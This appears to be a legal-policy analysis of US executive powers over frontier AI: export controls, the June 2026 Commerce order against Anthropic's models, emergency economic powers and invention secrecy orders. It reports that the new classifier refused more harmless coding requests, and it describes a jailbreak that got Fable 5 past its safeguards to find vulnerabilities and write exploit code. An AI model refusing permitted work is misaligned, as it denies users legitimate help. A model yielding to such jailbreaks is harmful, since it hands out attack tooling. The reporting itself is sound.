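Exclusion does little harm to a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon or its contractors. Export law affects more developers because it gives the Commerce Department power over what a company provides to foreign customers and foreign employees, and nearly every frontier developer has both. On June 12, 2026, the department used that power against Anthropic, and within hours the company had shut off its two newest models worldwide.

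### What the export rules cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) directs the president to control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It also covers Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, missiles or foreign military intelligence services, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

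The regulations apply to far more things than they restrict. They cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin elsewhere, except for the exclusions listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. This coverage includes software and "technology," which roughly means technical know-how. An exporter needs a license only if another rule requires one.

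The Commerce Control List contains many of those rules. It describes items by their technical features, so a chip maker can look up whether a product needs a license for a given country. BIS can also put a newly important item in a temporary category while deciding how to classify it.

An unlisted item can still need a license because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. Since the early 1990s, "catch-all" rules have required a license for any item that the exporter knows will help someone build a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Exporters count as knowing this if they are aware that it is highly probable, and they can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not learning the facts. In 2023 CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that these rules already applied to American AI models.

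The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in San Francisco, the law treats the employer as having exported them to China. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt.

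The regulations do not cover published technology or software, meaning that which the public can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This exception applies to model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share, but not to weights it keeps on its own servers. Export law therefore gives the government more control over models whose weights are unpublished.

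BIS can also notify a single company by private letter that particular exports now need a license. This "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and prevents disputes over what the exporter knew. Willful violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year and $10,000 under the DPA.

### Nvidia's letters

On August 26, 2022, the government told the chip maker Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The government cited the risk of military use. Nvidia warned investors that the requirement could affect about $400 million in quarterly sales to China, but it did not sue. Within days, the government allowed the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100. In October, BIS published general rules that covered similar chips from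 any company.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often as a first step toward public restrictions. In April 2025 the government required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

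### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to many countries and put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The control used the same threshold as the 2023 reporting mandate, 10²⁶ operations, and exempted models whose weights were already public.

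On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The administration promised a replacement, but its form and timing were unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS stopped enforcing the rule immediately, though formal repeal was a separate step. More than a year later, the law firm Mayer Brown still described a policy of non-enforcement in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

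Between 2023 and 2025, a developer could see that BIS acted quickly and that companies usually gave way. It had some reason to worry about sending weights to a foreign data center, at least until May 2025, but much less reason to worry about foreign customers using a model over the internet. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a company's servers was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. According to Mayer Brown, the industry relied widely on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

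### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Because Fable 5 was for the general public, Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

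The government had examined Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on reviewing models before release, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

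Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials phoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call, officials gave no details and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

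At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

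Americans could legally have kept using both models. But whether someone is a foreign person depends on citizenship and immigration status, which an internet address does not reveal. A French student in Boston, for example, is a foreign person with an American internet address. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and any answer to an unverified user might have broken the law, so it disabled both models for everyone.

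A developer that knew its users' nationalities could respond to a similar letter by cutting off only foreign nationals. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). If nationality checks become common, an export order will have much less effect inside the United States. It would still cost a developer its foreign revenue, and it could lock out foreign researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

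### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no specific evidence. Administration officials and allies gave the press a fuller account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

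Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that government recalls of models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

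Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic produced these results and had an obvious interest in them, but they are specific enough for others to check. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). That statement is too general to settle a dispute about what one jailbreak did. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have denied Chinese military intelligence that ability.

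The government had a stronger argument about future risk. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous uses. That is a reason for caution about any model with such abilities, but Anthropic was the only developer known to have received such a letter. Relations between the company and the administration were already hostile, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. It is unclear how much that hostility mattered, since Commerce lifted the controls quickly and the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month.

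### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence he had and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

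On June 26 Lutnick let the organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's final letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

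Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

The 2023 mandate only required developers to report on tests they ran themselves. Three years later, the government obtained a promise that its own testers could examine the model before release, without writing a rule. The export order was only part of the cause, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. But officials could now penalize the company if it stopped cooperating.

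### Is a prompt an export?

One of the two legal grounds cited in Lutnick's letter was a section of ECRA that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section before. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the section requires. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that BIS carries out for license applications. His testimony, even if correct about the letters in general, does not show that Commerce met the conditions for a control on emerging technology.

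The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The government could fairly argue that the order had to reach beyond those countries, because a user in Germany might pass the model's answers to China. But it is hard to describe every use by every foreigner as a specific export. The regulation also defines military-intelligence end use narrowly, as work on listed military items that supports an intelligence unit. BIS reviews license applications under the regulation with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little hope of getting the license that the letter required.

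Both grounds also depend on the idea that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is doubtful. The regulations define an export as the "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, Anthropic's system runs the model and returns only text, so the customer never receives the weights.

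For a foreign user inside the United States, Commerce would have to show that a release occurred. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it. A Fable user sees neither the model's code nor its architecture. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not, on its own, a release.

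In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That evidence is inconclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. But the bill and BIS's three advisory opinions together make the letter's reading of the law look new.

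Commerce's best reply may involve distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. If foreigners can extract much of a model's ability through ordinary access, the government could argue that such access amounts to a release. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation would also better justify an order against mass querying than one that barred a foreign visitor from asking a single question.

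Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable 5 wrote a working cyberattack for a foreign user, the answer might be information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover, and the user would clearly have received it. The June letter did not rely on this theory, since it named the models but not the dangerous outputs or any controlled items they would help to make. A narrower letter that identified both would have a better chance in court.

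Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the easiest part of a model to control because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights that never leave Anthropic's servers would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used the exception for published software. That defense seems weak because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

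Commerce therefore had a reasonable claim to control who handled the model weights, but a weak claim to control who sent prompts. According to the essay, sanctions law was an even weaker basis for the order.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority and asked the judge to vacate it. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on that argument.

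Another obstacle for Legion would have been that ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency. A challenger therefore generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they reasoned badly.

Anthropic had the clearest interest in suing but chose to negotiate. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work faster than litigation. Anthropic's experience supports this, since Commerce took 18 days to withdraw the export order, while the company had waited 27 days for its first court relief from the supply-chain designation. But by settling, Anthropic left the government free to use the same doubtful theory again.

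### A voluntary review

Fable 5 was supposed to test Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain new models before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft that Trump declined to sign had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and gave agencies until August 1 to create a classified test of cyber capabilities for determining which models qualify.

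A developer without access to a classified test cannot tell whether its model is covered, as it could with the published threshold in the 2023 order. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that a computing threshold is only a rough screen, because later training can make a model more capable without pushing it past the threshold. Testing a model's capabilities is a better way to find danger, but keeping the standard secret makes it harder for a company to plan or object.

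The order says that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, as Just Security observes, and the order cited none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the review as stopping short of licensing, and warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

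OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

### Is it a licensing system?

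*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. In its view, the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and the Anthropic order showed what could happen to a developer that refused. The administration reportedly finished the details of the review in early August but declined to publish them. They were still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026), another article by Conner.

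The administration denies that the review is mandatory, and in a narrow legal sense it is right, because a developer that skips the review breaks no law. A license requirement would make it illegal to release a model without permission, whereas here the government has to act after the release, using a power that may not cover ordinary use of a model.

In practice, the difference may not matter much to a company about to launch a product. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that developers that ignored the order's process now knew BIS could restrict their models with the "tools at our disposal". A voluntary program backed by that penalty works much like a license, but without some protections that a license law would normally provide, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and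 a way to appeal.

The threat's effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. The company agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic order, which it must have noticed. But OpenAI said the decision was part of its ongoing work with the government, and it had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers. The Center for American Progress treats the release as proof that the threat worked. The timing is consistent with that view, but OpenAI might have agreed to the limits without the threat.

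In October, Emil Michael made the threat more openly, vowing in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the justification for excluding Anthropic from defense supply chains, was by then also on Trump's new task force on superintelligence. After June, developers had good reason to believe him, but also reason to doubt that cooperating would protect them, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and still received Lutnick's letter three days after the launch.

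## Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that underlies most US economic sanctions, lets the president control almost any dealing in property in which a foreigner has an interest. It does not require an export, whereas Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on the doubtful idea that answering a foreigner's prompt is one. Biden relied on IEEPA in the 2023 order for a requirement on cloud companies, and Trump relied on it in 2025 for tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down.

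### Three conditions

The president must first declare a national emergency, which is easy to do. According to the Institute for Law & AI, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 when it wrote its survey of these powers, 65 of them based solely or mainly on IEEPA. Dozens remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president may veto.

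The emergency must also concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat", coming wholly or substantially from abroad, to national security, foreign policy or the economy. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review the president's declaration at all.

Finally, the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The president may then investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit the transaction. The maximum penalties for a willful violation are the same as under export law. IEEPA lets the president freeze property, but it allows him to take ownership only of some foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

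### Foreign customers and domestic training

A developer that sells a subscription in Germany is dealing with a foreign national, so the sale meets the last condition. So does a cloud company's rental of chips to a Chinese start-up, or a developer's sale of shares to a foreign fund. A separate system also reviews some foreign investments. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order.

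IEEPA would not let the president control an American company's training of a model in Texas with its own chips, American money and American staff. The president could cite a foreign threat, such as spies who want to steal the weights, but no foreigner has an interest in the chips or the weights, so there is no transaction for IEEPA to control. A foreign shareholder would give the government only a weak argument. Shareholders do not own the company's servers, and the Treasury Department normally treats a company as frozen only if sanctioned people own at least half of it.

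*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concludes that courts would probably not let a president use IEEPA to force American companies to submit their models for government review. Its discussion of the idea is only two sentences long, but the lack of a foreign interest is a good reason to agree with the conclusion.

A president could still regulate the model indirectly. The Institute suggests requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. Developers generally sell the same model everywhere, so a condition on foreign sales would in practice also apply to the model sold in the United States. A company could avoid the evaluations only by giving up its foreign revenue or keeping the model for internal use.

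### The cloud-customer proposal

Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order directed Commerce to make American cloud companies report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Under Section 4.2(d), foreign resellers of those services would have to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Without such checks, a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips might rent them instead.

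In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that he was building on an existing emergency, which President Barack Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. Trump had extended that emergency to cloud services in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office.

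On January 29, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out both presidents' orders. It would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

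This reporting duty would have applied only if the provider knew of the transaction, but Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness from willful blindness, so a provider that rented thousands of advanced chips to a foreign customer could not protect itself by not asking what they were for.

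The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted separate rules for AI and ordinary cybersecurity, and thought programs to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. The second objection is fairly strong for hackers, who can open small accounts with stolen identities. It is weaker for a frontier training run, because the customer must pay an enormous bill and use the chips for weeks. The Institute found that this part of the order caused much less controversy than the DPA mandate.

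Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and no final rule followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the proposal as "processing consultation". According to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 order halted the rulemaking under it. The reports on training runs did depend on that order, but the identity checks were also based on Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation left in place, so Commerce could have gone ahead with them.

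The government used export law when it returned to the problem in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with roughly 100,000 for a reportable cluster under the 2023 order. The new rule puts the burden on chip suppliers, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to identify every foreign customer.

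### The exception for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. It covers, for example, publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. A separate exception protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

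Courts applied the Berman Amendment to TikTok in 2020, after Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. On September 27, hours before TikTok was due to be removed from American app stores, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, D.C., blocked that part of the ban. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not videos. Nichols replied that the ban would at least indirectly stop Americans from exchanging films, photographs and news with people abroad, and that the statute also forbids indirect regulation. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by three TikTok creators, and in December Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions.

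Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban because it raised serious First Amendment questions, especially for Chinese speakers in the United States who had no real substitute for the app. Biden revoked both bans in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided how far the Berman Amendment extends. Congress later passed a statute that named TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

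Nobody knows whether the exception covers AI models. A developer could argue that a file of weights is digital information, much like the contents of a compact disk. But the Institute, discussing the First Amendment, notes that weights are "purely functional rather than communicative", since a computer uses them as instructions and no human can read them. A judge might distinguish them from films and books for the same reason.

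A model's answers look much more like publications than its weights do, but the Treasury Department's sanctions rules generally limit the exception for informational materials to material that already exists in finished form at the time of the transaction. A finished set of weights meets that test, but an answer written on request does not. The developer's best reply would be that the statute also bars regulating informational materials "indirectly", and that an order cutting off foreign subscribers would stop a great deal of ordinary text from crossing the border, as the TikTok ban would have stopped videos.

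Legion LegalTech argued in its abandoned lawsuit over the June 2026 order that Fable 5 and its outputs were both informational materials. The case was a poor test of that argument because the order was based on export law, which does not contain the Berman Amendment.

### The ruling against the tariffs

On February 1, 2025, Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China under IEEPA, citing illegal drugs. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner, citing the trade deficit. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the statute does not authorize tariffs.

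The majority relied on the statute's wording. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the word does not ordinarily include taxing, and the government could not identify any other statute in which it does. In IEEPA, the word also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. None of the eight other verbs listed with "regulate" involves raising money.

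Roberts also argued that the tariffs failed under the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three rejected the government's claim that the doctrine does not apply to emergency statutes. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and two others dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only the sections a majority joined are binding precedent, so the discussion of the major questions doctrine is not binding.

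The ruling does little to protect a developer's foreign business. The majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and the second group includes an American AI company with customers abroad. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The decision would be a serious obstacle to a president who charged developers a fee on every foreign subscription, but a president could cite it in support of banning those subscriptions.

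IEEPA would be harder to use to license training inside the United States. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably require clear authority from Congress, and Kagan and the justices who joined her would look for that authority in the statute's text, which requires a foreign interest. The dissenters might not support the government either. Kavanaugh wanted to relax the major questions doctrine for foreign affairs, but all the dissenters had previously applied it to domestic programs.

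### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows a president who has proclaimed a war or national emergency to close certain facilities, or to let a government department use or control them in return for compensation, if national security or defense requires it. It does not require any foreign connection. For a data center, this would come closer to a government takeover than anything in today's DPA.

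The section applies to radio stations and to any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added such devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could follow radio signals to American cities.

Computer chips do emit radiation in that range, and the Institute thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI. It reads the phrase about navigation to include machines that run AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". But a judge would more naturally ask whether a pilot could steer by the device's signal, and a server running a chatbot that can plan a route doesn't emit such a signal.

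The next subsection, 606(d), is another reason for doubt. It separately covers facilities for wire communication, and the president can use it only during a war or the threat of one. If 606(c) already covered every networked computer, a president could avoid that stricter condition by declaring an ordinary emergency. The Institute considers it unlikely that a president would use 606(c) to oversee AI, and says doing so would be unprecedented.

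### How credible the two powers are

IEEPA clearly covers an AI company's dealings with foreign customers, apart from the unsettled exception for informational materials, but it is poorly suited to purely domestic training. Section 606(c) would reach domestic data centers only on a strained reading.

A president can use either power quickly. Trump announced his first IEEPA tariffs on the same day he declared the emergencies he cited to justify them. Action under the same statute can take years when an agency has to write detailed rules. Nearly six years after Trump's January 2021 order, cloud companies were still not required under it to identify their foreign customers.

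Past use also favors IEEPA over Section 606(c), which has no comparable record with computers. Presidents have used IEEPA for decades to block property and forbid transactions, and in 2020 Trump used it against two widely used apps. That record makes an order against foreign access to a model plausible, but it offers little support for an order to stop a training run.

The courts have not always stopped emergency orders quickly. TikTok won its first injunction 52 days after Trump's order, before the app-store ban took effect. The companies that challenged the tariffs also won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their rulings during the appeals. Importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided the case, more than a year after the first tariffs. A developer that lost its foreign customers for that long could suffer badly even if it eventually won.

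Trump has been more willing than any earlier president to stretch IEEPA, but his administration has preferred export law for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November rule on remote access to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury runs most IEEPA sanctions, so its officials knew that statute well, but they still worked through export controls. Commerce can impose export controls without a declared emergency and without working around the Berman Amendment.

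## Invention secrecy orders and classification

Export controls and emergency powers mostly affect an AI company's dealings with foreigners. To stop American researchers from describing a new training method to other Americans, the government would need the power to restrict information within the country. Congress has granted such powers in two areas. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies suppress inventions disclosed in patent applications, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it.

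### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In 1917 Congress let the government withhold patents in wartime to keep useful inventions from the enemy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power beyond wartime, although Congress never explained why the government needed it in peacetime, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

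The Patent and Trademark Office screens applications for inventions that might harm national security if published. If a government agency has a property interest in an invention, often because it paid for the research, it can demand a secrecy order. If the invention is wholly private, the office shows the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another agency designated by the president. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to issue an order if one of those agencies concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security".

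The Patent Office described three kinds of secrecy order in the Federal Register in November 2025. The first allows wide use of the invention but forbids disclosures that would amount to unlawful exports. The second applies the rules for classified material to applications that contain classified data. The third, a general secrecy order, covers everything else. Examiners keep working on an application under any of these orders until they find that the invention qualifies for a patent. The office does not grant the patent or publish the application until the agency that requested the order agrees to lift it.

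An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed any number of times by affirming that the national interest still requires it. The act also lets orders run without renewal during a war or a declared national emergency. Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation kept orders in force this way until March 1979.

Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits the inventor's claims against the government.

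The inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift or relax an order, but the office forwards the request to a defense agency, which decides it. The inventor can appeal that decision to the Secretary of Commerce, but the act provides no appeal to a court. The House committee found that by 1980 no judge had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2007), a research group, wrote that nobody had successfully challenged the constitutionality of orders on private inventors.

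Inventors can claim compensation for the harm an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention, but only after the Patent Office tells them that it would otherwise grant the patent. If the agency behind the order thinks $20 million would be fair, the inventor wants $50 million, and they cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of its own figure, or $15 million, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

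Few inventors have collected compensation for secrecy orders. The House committee heard that the Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten. The large settlements went to companies that had the money to wait. General Electric received $400,000 in 1977, plus a license fee, in a dispute over a radar invention that the government had kept secret from 1941 to 1945. Inventors who have not yet sold anything will also struggle to prove a loss, as the patent attorney Steve Hansen points out in *Your patent sucks* (2026).

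### How many orders there are

The Patent Office reports its secrecy orders by fiscal year, and FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the figures. Officials call orders imposed on private inventors "John Doe" orders.

| Fiscal year | In force at year-end | New orders | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
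| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. For fiscal 2025, Hansen reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. That total exceeds the 6,149 that the House committee reported for the end of 1958, after the rapid growth of the early Cold War.

The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so 18 orders are roughly one per 33,000 applications. The risk of an order is surely higher in fields that interest the military, but nobody outside the government can calculate it, because officials had not released their criteria when FAS examined the 2018 figures.

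No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be publicly documented. Breaking Silence Press, which campaigns for changes to the Invention Secrecy Act, says AI patents are "now entering the suppression pipeline", but its summary does not identify one. Agencies have used the act against civilian computing research before, including cryptographic inventions in 1978, and some of the recent military orders may well involve AI. This is hard to confirm because the Patent Office's figures do not sort orders by technology, and an inventor who described a suppressed method to a reporter would commit a crime.

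### A secrecy order on a training method

A developer might invent a method that halves the computing power needed to train a frontier model and apply for a patent. If the National Security Agency read the application and asked for secrecy, the developer would probably receive a general secrecy order, assuming the method contained no classified data and no export rule covered it.

The developer could keep training models with the method, since the act punishes disclosure and unauthorized foreign patent filings but not use. It could also sell access to those models as long as their answers did not reveal how it had trained them. In the 1960s, a company called Conductron similarly made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft while its patent application was under a secrecy order. The tiles were also classified, and Conductron complained that it could not tell most engineers in government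 and industry that the material existed.

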